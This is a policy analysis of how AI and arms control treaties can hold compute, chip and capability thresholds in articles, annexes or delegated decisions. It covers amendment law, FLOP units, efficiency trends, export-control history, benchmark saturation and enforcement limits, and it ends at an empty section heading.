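# Where to Put Technical Thresholds in an Arms Control or AI Treaty: Treaty Text, Annexes and Delegated Decisions

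## What a threshold is and where a treaty can hold it

A technical threshold is a number in an agreement, with its unit, at which a ban, duty or exemption begins or ends. Arms control treaties have used such numbers for a century. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the displacement of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, capped underground nuclear tests at an explosive yield of 150 kilotons. Since 2023 several groups have drafted agreements that would put similar limits on artificial intelligence, usually on the amount of computation a developer may use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early example.

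A later draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. A drafter who accepts that figure could put it in an article of the treaty, where states would need a formal amendment to change it, or in an annex with its own, shorter amendment procedure. Alternatively, the article could ban training above whatever level a council sets, so that the figure appears only in a decision the council can replace at its next meeting. The ceiling is the same in all three cases when the treaty takes effect, but it may differ five years later because some of these texts are easier to change than others.

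Drafters use numbers partly because words leave more room for dispute. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits any nuclear explosion that spreads "radioactive debris" beyond the territory of the state that carries it out. *Legal Aspects of Bilateral Arms Control Treaties* (Graham and Ifft, 1991), written by two American officials with years of experience in arms negotiations, reports that the English word includes radioactive gas, while its Russian counterpart, which has equal legal status, means only particles. Years of charges and denials followed. Parties can still disagree about what a number counts, so most thresholds also need a definition of the unit.

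### The layers of a treaty

A treaty's articles are the numbered provisions of its main text, and they normally contain the basic bargain. New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear arms, sets its central limits in Article II. The last articles, known as the final clauses, cover matters such as amendment, entry into force, withdrawal and the status of annexes. The UN handbook *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003) describes these clauses as mainly procedural but warns that they can significantly affect a treaty's substance. They directly affect a threshold because they usually contain the rule for changing it.

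In US–Soviet and US–Russian practice, a protocol is a longer document that accompanies a treaty's articles and contains definitions, data and procedures. The INF Treaty of 1987, which eliminated two classes of American and Soviet missiles, came with a 73-page database on missiles, launchers and bases. Its negotiators called the attached documents "integral parts" of the treaty to stress their importance, but Graham and Ifft note that both sides understood the documents would have been equally binding without the label. A protocol can also be a treaty in its own right, such as the Kyoto Protocol, which states joined separately from its parent climate convention.

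Annexes, which some treaties call appendices or schedules, come below or beside the protocol. Drafters use them for technical detail, especially long lists and diagrams that would clutter the articles. The order of the layers varies by treaty. In New START, the three annexes are attached to the Protocol rather than to the articles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, a commentary the US government supplied to the Senate.

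An agreed statement records a technical point that the negotiators settled alongside the main text. The two US–Soviet agreements of 1972 on missiles and missile defence ran to only four pages each, with a few agreed statements that the negotiators initialled on the day of signature. The SALT II Treaty of 1979 had nearly 100 agreed statements and "common understandings", a related form that the negotiators had meant to keep for questions of interpretation. Agreed statements can change what counts towards a limit. Under one agreed statement to New START, decoys and ballast on the front of a nuclear-armed missile do not count as warheads.

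A treaty body is a council, conference, commission or secretariat that a treaty sets up to run it. It can set a number only as far as an article of the treaty gives it the power to do so. *Article VII* in an early web version of the MIRI draft, published on the companion website to If Anyone Builds It, a book on AI risk, is an example of complete delegation. Under it, the treaty's agency may restrict how fast chips run and how quickly data passes between them, but the article gives no figure for either.

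The outermost layer is guidance outside the treaty, including technical manuals, model procedures and unilateral declarations by governments. Three such declarations, on missile defence and one type of submarine missile, accompany New START. The commentary for the Senate classes them as neither part of the treaty nor legally binding. An AI counterpart might be a manual on estimating the FLOP of a training run from a data centre's records. Experts could update it every month, but a state that ignored it would break no obligation unless a treaty article required states to follow it.

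### What the law of treaties settles

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for how states make, interpret and change treaties. Its rules on amendment codify customary international law, so they also matter to states that never joined the Convention.

Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title and "whether embodied in a single instrument or in two or more related instruments". A limit on training in a separate document can therefore be as much a part of the treaty as one in its first article, provided the states consented to both.

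Article 31, on interpretation, treats the preamble and annexes as part of the text. Lawyers often cite this rule for the status of annexes, but it does not prove on its own that an annex creates duties, since a preamble is also part of the text and usually creates none. Drafting practice provides better support. Guidance from the ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization, describes an annex as an integral part of a treaty, binding unless the treaty expressly provides otherwise. Many treaties, such as the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, include a sentence to this effect, and a drafter would be prudent to do the same.

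A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in an annex would normally forbid the same training runs as one in an article, and a state that allowed a larger run would break the treaty either way. The placement mainly determines who can change the number, how fast, and with whose consent.

Article 31 also requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take into account later agreements between the parties about its meaning, as well as later practice that shows such an agreement. The United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, discussed at its sixty-sixth session how decisions of a conference of states parties can result in such an agreement. A conference with no power to amend an AI treaty might still settle, by common agreement, how to count an operation, which would change what the treaty permits without changing the printed figure.

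### Amendment and simplified change

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention set the default rules for changing a treaty. Under Article 39, the parties may amend it by agreement, and the ordinary rules for concluding treaties apply unless the treaty provides otherwise. For multilateral treaties, Article 40 adds that every contracting state must be notified of a proposed amendment and may take part in negotiating it, but the resulting amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it.

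Suppose that an AI treaty with 100 parties has no amendment clause, and 70 of them agree to lower the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The other 30 keep the old ceiling, which also continues to govern relations between them and the 70 because it is the only one both sides accepted. A laboratory in one of the 30 could go on training at 5 × 10^23 FLOP without putting its government in breach. Some arms limits could survive such a split, but it would defeat the purpose of the MIRI draft, since Scher and colleagues hold that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

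Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits some of the parties to a multilateral treaty to modify it among themselves. If the treaty neither provides for such a change nor prohibits it, they may make the change as long as it leaves the other parties' rights and obligations untouched and does not depart from a provision on which the treaty's purpose depends. Two leading AI powers could probably use this rule to accept a lower ceiling between themselves, but they could hardly use it to allow each other a higher one.

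These default rules apply only where a treaty has no amendment rule of its own, and most modern treaties have one. The United Nations Charter's rule differs sharply from the default. An amendment comes into force for every member, including those that voted against it, once two thirds of the General Assembly have adopted it and two thirds of the members, including all the permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it.

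In the chapters that follow, an amendment is a change made by the treaty's full procedure. That procedure usually requires states to ratify the change, meaning that they formally consent to be bound by it, often after a vote in the national legislature. A simplified change is a change to technical or administrative provisions made by a shorter procedure, for which the treaty requires no new ratification. However, the United Nations handbook notes that treaties have often used "amendment", "revision" and "modification" interchangeably, so a drafter has to read what a clause requires rather than rely on its title.

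The INF Treaty shows why the distinction became necessary. Its negotiators made the protocols integral parts of the treaty but expected some of their contents, such as the data on missiles and bases, to change often. Each correction might have needed ratification, so the negotiators provided that technical changes to "improve the viability and effectiveness" of the treaty would not count as amendments. Graham and Ifft regard this as a novel legal form. The two governments soon used it to make a few changes to the text while they worked out a 150-page memorandum on inspection procedures.

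That device works well for a list of missile bases. It is much harder to decide whether to use it for the central number of an AI treaty. Raising the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP changes only one digit, and a negotiator could call it a technical update, but it would permit training runs ten times as large. The Vienna Convention does not distinguish technical provisions from political ones, so if the treaty doesn't either, the parties will argue about the distinction when someone first proposes a change.

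A number written into a treaty article is not necessarily hard to change. The MIRI draft puts its ceiling in Article II, among the definitions, but Article IV allows a technical body to modify it.

### The units of an AI limit

FLOP is short for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up most of the computation in training a model. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, measures speed, so FLOP and FLOP/s differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour. A treaty that confused them would limit speed when it meant to limit total operations, or the reverse.

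NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, a format that stores each number in 16 binary digits. Sixteen of these chips at full speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. A thousand would reach 10^24 in about twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom work at their rated speed. A treaty might limit both the operations used in training and the number of chips anyone may own without supervision, because a forbidden training run would be impractically slow on only a few chips.

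An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing speed equal to that of one H100. It puts chips from different manufacturers on a single scale, so that a chip with twice the speed counts as two. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a related score that also takes account of the number format. Scher and colleagues define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the inputs,

where MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations consists of one multiplication and one addition, hence the factor of 2. For the H100 the first two terms come to 989, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. The bit length is there because many chips run faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit arithmetic gets the same score in both.

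Small choices in these definitions can change what a limit covers. The web version of the draft, in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, rounds the speed of the H100 to 990 TFLOP/s and its TPP to 15,840, a difference of about 0.1 percent that would matter only to someone building right up to the limit. The definitions of FLOP differ more. Scher and colleagues count either the 16-bit equivalent of the operations or their total in the format used, whichever is higher. The 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. A run of 10^24 operations in 16-bit arithmetic exactly reaches the ceiling under Scher and colleagues' definition. Under the 32-bit definition, one could argue that it counts as half that amount or not at all.

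All these units measure what goes into a model. A capability threshold is set by what the finished model can do, such as its score on a test of skill in breaking into computer networks. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, since it is the source of the danger. They settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the FLOP of a run in advance. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, has been rising, so a fixed FLOP limit permits increasingly capable models.

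### Five jobs a number can do

Numbers in a treaty serve different purposes, and a drafter has to know the purpose of each one before choosing where to put it. The AI examples below all come from the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Job | Weapons example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban what exceeds a limit | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty forbids underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. | No one may conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP. |
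| Trigger a duty | Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare plants whose yearly output of certain listed chemicals passes a set quantity. | A state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it begins. |
| Exempt small amounts | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can exempt small stocks of nuclear material from its safeguards at a state's request. | Owners may keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. |
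| Define a unit or counting rule | Each deployed heavy bomber counts as one warhead under New START. | One H100-equivalent is 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. |
| Set inspection effort | The IAEA plans inspections around the "significant quantity", the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out a bomb. | Inspectors should be able to reach any large chip cluster within 12 hours of an airport with international flights. |

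A single figure can have more than one legal effect. Runs above 10^22 FLOP must be reported and those below it are exempt, so raising the figure to spare small developers also reduces what inspectors learn about mid-sized runs. The effects of thresholds also differ between proposals. The 2023 draft has a "Moratorium Threshold", above which states would prohibit AI systems, and a "Danger Threshold", above which they would regulate them. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post from the Effective Altruism community, summarises a proposal in which passing a compute threshold brings strict oversight and audits. A mistake in that kind of threshold means paperwork and delay for a developer, while a mistake in a ban can stop a harmless project outright or let a dangerous one through.

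Counting rules deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they determine what a numerical limit means and may rest on debatable arguments. New START limits each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and counts the warheads actually on each missile. The same method would have counted every bomber as zero, because neither side keeps nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers day to day. The negotiators compromised on one warhead per bomber. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* justifies this "discounted" figure by arguing that bombers are too slow for a surprise first strike.

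The same dependence would exist in an AI treaty. Suppose an article sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP and only a full amendment can change it, but a council decides how to count operations in different number formats. If the council ruled that a 16-bit operation counts as half, developers using that format could double the size of their largest runs without any legislature having voted on the change. The number and the counting rule therefore need comparable protection, because the limit can be changed through whichever has the weaker procedure.

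### Stability, amendability and obsolescence

When states accept a threshold, they give something up, often permanently. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty, for example, scrapped dozens of capital ships. A government that has closed data centres or dismantled weapons in exchange for a limit on its rivals will want assurance that the limit cannot change without its consent. Putting the number in an article and requiring ratification for any change gives the firmest assurance treaty law can offer. It also lets a legislature see exactly what it is approving.

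That protection also makes it harder to update clauses far less contentious than a weapons limit, as the International Labour Organization found. ITCILO's *Drafting practice* explains that a provision in one of the organisation's conventions can be changed only by revising the convention itself. To bring its existing conventions into line with new standard final clauses, the organisation had to adopt two further conventions, in 1946 and 1961.

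Technology keeps changing while such procedures run. Graham and Ifft complained that weapons development overtook diplomats during long negotiations, when SALT II had taken seven years and START nine. Obsolescence is a worse problem for a compute limit because it always makes the limit weaker. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models below 10^24 FLOP, even though no state has agreed to relax the ban. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling below the training compute of some existing models partly to leave a margin for this, but the margin only delays the limit's obsolescence.

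An easy procedure for changing the ceiling would let the parties lower it as efficiency rises, but it would also let them raise it. Companies that want larger training runs would focus their lobbying on whichever body holds that power, and states without a seat there would have little say in a rule that binds them. Scher and colleagues suggest that many of their numbers might not belong in a final agreement, and they point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details of inspection to separate agreements between each state and the IAEA. Those details govern how inspectors check compliance, while a training ceiling is much closer to the treaty's central obligation. The precedent therefore supports delegating the numbers used for inspection better than it supports delegating the ceiling.

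People who agree that a treaty should delegate threshold changes can still disagree about whose consent those changes need. In both versions of the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may change the FLOP thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but only for thirty days. After that, the version by Scher and colleagues requires approval from a council that initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. *Article III*, the version from If Anyone Builds It, requires only a majority vote in a council of fifteen states.

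## Estimating how long a compute, chip or capability threshold stays useful

Drafters need a rough idea of how often a threshold will need changing before they choose between a slow and a fast procedure for changing it. A compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. If ordinary models grow past it, the threshold is too low, and a rule meant for a few leading developers covers dozens of companies. It can also become too high, once algorithms are efficient enough for developers to train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. Both can happen to the same threshold at once, although the first calls for raising it and the second for lowering it.

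Within a few years, a fixed compute threshold can cover many more models than it did when it was set. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, and two had used more than 10^26. Extrapolating from past growth, it forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. At the median, a regulator with staff for 30 models would have more than five times as many to examine. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, a developer that trains at 10^25 FLOP today would reach 10^26 in about 20 months.

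A ban stops developers from crossing the threshold, so pressure to raise it grows each year as more companies can afford a banned training run.

### How fast efficiency gains undercut a ceiling

Suppose a capability needs C0 FLOP of training compute today, and efficiency gains divide that requirement by g every year. After t years it needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t.

A ceiling T below C0 stays useful until C(t) falls to T. Its useful life in years is therefore

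L = log(C0 / T) / log(g).

The ratio C0 / T is the safety margin. The formula is easy to use, but estimates of g differ enormously.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the standard estimate in 2024, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That gives a g of roughly 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimated a similar g of about 3.5 from data on the length of tasks AI systems can complete, but it relied on only two model families to isolate the effect of compute.

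Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g at about 6. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to efficiency. The estimate of g depends heavily on which family is used. It is about 4 a year with LLaMA 2 and about 20 with LLaMA 3.1. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50.

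MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For each level of capability, it tracks how the least compute used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median of these trends is 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights is 60. The author forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. MIRI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and a rapid fall strengthens its case for acting early, but its numbers overlap with those of less committed researchers. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early 2026 review from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10 and an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though its author cautioned that his guess could easily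 change.

The following table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. The last column shows how long a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, set with a tenfold margin, would stay below the compute that the capability requires.

| g per year | Whose estimate | Halving time | FLOP needed after three years | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^23 | 25 months |
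| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 3.6 months | 10^22 | 12 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^21 | 10 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 | 7 months |

The highest rate is very unlikely to last three years, because reproducing a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today would then take 13 hours on a single H100 at its rated speed. But the rate could hold for the first seven months, which is long enough to use up a tenfold margin.

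Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Even at the slow rate, a g of 3, developers could match it under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP 15 months after its release, in the spring of 2026.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 figure covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and its data end before reasoning models appeared. MIRI's figure also includes post-training, the later tuning that makes the model useful, and it measures how efficiently developers can repeat what somebody has already done. That catch-up rate is appropriate for a capability that already exists, but it may be too high for one nobody has reached, because a developer catching up can learn from the leader's published methods and outputs. Under a successful ban,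 there would be no leader above the ceiling to learn from.

It is less clear whether past rates of algorithmic progress would continue under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many measured gains depend on scale, so growth in compute may explain more of them than a stream of new inventions does. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than the older LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a decomposition in which scale-dependent changes produced a factor of 2,700 out of a total gain of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9 percent a year. If only that part continued under a cap, a tenfold margin would last about 25 years.

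Drafting on that assumption would be rash. The experiments behind it used at most 10^18 FLOP, and their results were extrapolated to 10^23. They also left out better data and post-training. Researchers may also have favoured methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting constraint on compute could lead them to methods that make increasingly good use of small runs. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought, a research organisation, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from the past.

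AI systems that do research could also raise g. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a takeoff in which, for the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with the most capable system as with one that only automates coding. Development at full speed takes about 15 months to cover the first half of the model's capability scale and about three months to cover the second. These results depend on assumptions, including a doubling of installed compute every six months, but they show how an estimate of a threshold's useful life based on a constant g could be far too long.

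### What training FLOP misses

Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run, for instance by using more compute for inference, which means running the finished model. They can let it reason longer or try a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that performs like one trained with 10^27 when its operator multiplies its inference compute by 10,000. In a similar example, *Beyond Training* (2026) describes heavy inference reducing the training requirement from 10^26 to 10^24. Both examples are illustrations, not measurements, but if they are even roughly right, inference could use up a hundredfold margin in training compute on the day a treaty enters into force.

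The same work lists three other ways to stay under a training threshold, taken from an analysis by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse components of other models, or expand an existing model. Each method uses the results of computation already done, so a treaty has to specify whether those earlier operations count towards the new run.

Distillation raises the same problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. At that ratio, if the teacher's FLOP do not count, a developer can keep most of a model's capabilities under a limit more than thirty times lower than the compute used to train it. The strongest models that exist when a treaty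 takes effect could all serve as teachers, including those far above its ceiling.

Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that dangerous amounts of inference may require large clusters, which a treaty's inspectors would already monitor. The treaty could also add a second, lower threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests covering every model above 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and models above perhaps 10^24 FLOP whose post-training lets them benefit from extra inference. That would narrow the gap left by inference scaling, but the treaty would then have two thresholds to maintain.

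### American computer limits, 1993 to 2006

In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a set speed to certain countries. It measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996 it sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Israel, had separate limits for civilian and military buyers until August 2000.

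| Date of change or announcement | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 military limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, counted seven revisions to the limit since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase. Five of the seven came in the 30 months from July 1999. Ordinary hardware was overtaking the limits. When the government announced that it would raise the limit to 85,000 MTOPS, Pentium III chips in personal computers ran at about 930 to 2,630 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The fastest exceeded the limit that had applied to military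 buyers in tier 3 until a year earlier.

Congress had meanwhile slowed the changes. After reports that Russian and Chinese military research facilities had acquired American supercomputers, a 1997 law required a 180-day review before the president could change the 2,000 MTOPS level (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997). In the July 1999 increase, the civilian limit rose at once, but the military limit and the level for advance notice to the government had to wait (Federal Register, 1999). The six-month wait ended on January 23, 2000 (White House, 2000). The administration announced the next increase on February 1, when the new military limit had been in force for nine days.

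With that announcement, the administration asked Congress to shorten the wait to one month so that its decisions could "move as quickly as the market", the Arms Control Association reported. The computer industry lobbied for 30 days and accepted 60, according to Baumgartner's *Computer Export Controls* (2005).

Even with a shorter wait, the limits would have missed clusters, because they applied to single machines and by 2000 buyers could link many uncontrolled computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached 70,000 MTOPS while the limit stood at 28,000. One of its examples was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Government and industry experts told the auditors that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. An advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none would have solved the clustering problem.

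Faster changes also brought weaker scrutiny. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from an industry coalition, and the president's report justified it by predicting that ten companies would soon sell servers of that speed. GAO contacted all ten and found one that did. It also found little analysis of what foreign armed forces could do with such computers, although the law required it. The State Department made the reasonable argument that clustering had made control of single machines ineffective, but the president's report did not include it.

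The United States changed its limit before the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the voluntary forum of 33 countries that coordinates such controls, had agreed. The group followed within a year, raising its own limit from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in December 2002 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). The same could happen with an AI treaty if its leading party decides that a ceiling has become obsolete.

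After a December 2005 Wassenaar agreement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the MTOPS metric with "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops, and set new control levels to match. GAO (2006) reports that the president had described the new formula as more accurate and easier to calculate.

### Training thresholds in current law

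Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has additional duties, but may try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission, the Union's executive, can change the figure through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Act lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons for a change, so its drafters expected that the figure could become too high or too low.

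Two US federal policies that used a threshold of 10^26 FLOP ended for political reasons before technology made the threshold obsolete. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule issued the same month, controlled certain models above that threshold. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

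State laws still use the figure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. California's law directs a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year, but changing them requires new legislation.

According to *Beyond Training*, neither the EU threshold nor the revoked executive order attached any obligation to inference compute. Even if the Commission lowered the 10^25 FLOP threshold to follow efficiency gains, it could still miss a smaller model whose capability comes from longer reasoning.

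### Products built to fit a chip limit

Manufacturers can make a chip threshold obsolete much faster than general progress does, by designing products that stay below it. The US export rule of October 2022 covered advanced chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated in the same way as TPP, and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's A100 met both criteria, with a score of 4,992 and a transfer rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

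Within about a month NVIDIA was offering the A800 to Chinese customers. It had the processing speed of the A100 but a transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence under the new limit. The H800, a similar variant of the H100, followed in 2023. The government had chosen to limit the transfer rate because training a large model requires many chips to work together. But a lower transfer rate reduced the value of each chip far less than a ban on the chip would have.

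In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the transfer-rate test and controlled all data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, and controlled data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or higher. Without a density limit, a buyer could have reached the restricted performance by combining several smaller chips. The original limit was in force for a year, but a company with a reason to design around it needed only weeks to do so.

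Manufacturers would have the same incentive under a treaty threshold in any unit, if a small change could move a product across the line. A threshold that covers only products meeting two tests is especially weak, because a manufacturer can give up whichever feature matters less to its customers.

### Tests that run out of room

A limit on capability would not become outdated as algorithms improve, but it depends on a test that can still distinguish stronger systems from weaker ones. Benchmarks can no longer do this when the best systems approach the maximum score, which researchers call saturation. Ho and colleagues observe that most recent benchmarks saturate within one to two years, and some within months.

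Progress since then has been just as fast. At the end of 2025, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was still among the more difficult tests on their scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The correction dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). A treaty that named the original test would have needed a way to correct it.

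The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the best AI score at 0.5 percent. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 percent in July, roughly four times the previous best. By September the result depended on the software that connected the model to the puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from the foundation, gives 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that used features OpenAI had designed. Under a treaty limit of 70 percent, the same model would have been legal or illegal depending on which set-up was used.

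METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a more open-ended measure. Its "time horizon" is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. A little over a year later, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks give unreliable results beyond 16 hours. The scale has no maximum, but METR or others must keep creating longer tasks to measure longer horizons.

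A treaty could put several tests on a common scale, as Ho and colleagues did, and let experts replace saturated tests without changing the limit. But a single overall score can hide a particular strength. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involved images. Parties that fear a model's skill at breaking into networks therefore need a test of that skill.

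### The enforcement breaking point

A compute ceiling low enough to prevent a dangerous model can still fail if nobody can check compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, define an enforcement breaking point as the compute threshold, in FLOP or an equivalent measure, at which an enforcement policy loses its effect. They divide enforcement into three tasks for a treaty body: keeping monitored chips from forbidden uses, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding existing chips that somebody has hidden.

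As dangerous training needs fewer chips, the search for hidden chips fails first. Inspectors already know where the monitored chips are, and few factories can make new ones, but a hidden facility gets harder to tell from its surroundings as it shrinks. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look out of place on a 2,000-square-metre building. One with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

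The estimate that detection works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes from a single open-source study, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier for satellite images. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder, and they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

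Converting a facility size into a FLOP threshold also requires an assumption about how long a violator could train unnoticed. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. Once a dangerous model needs less than that, satellite images alone cannot give much assurance against a patient violator. A treaty with a ceiling of 10^24 operations therefore depends on chip tracking, inspections and informants from its first day. If those measures kept any hidden cluster below 1,000 H100-equivalents, the level below which verification gives little assurance would fall to roughly 10^25 operations.

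Barnett argues that as compute requirements fall, the parties must both lower the training ceiling and monitor smaller clusters, since these can then train what once required a large data centre. If efficiency kept rising until a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, he thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible. He therefore expects that restraint for more than a few months would also require some limits on AI research, which would amount to an attempt to hold down g.

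### Giving each number an expected life

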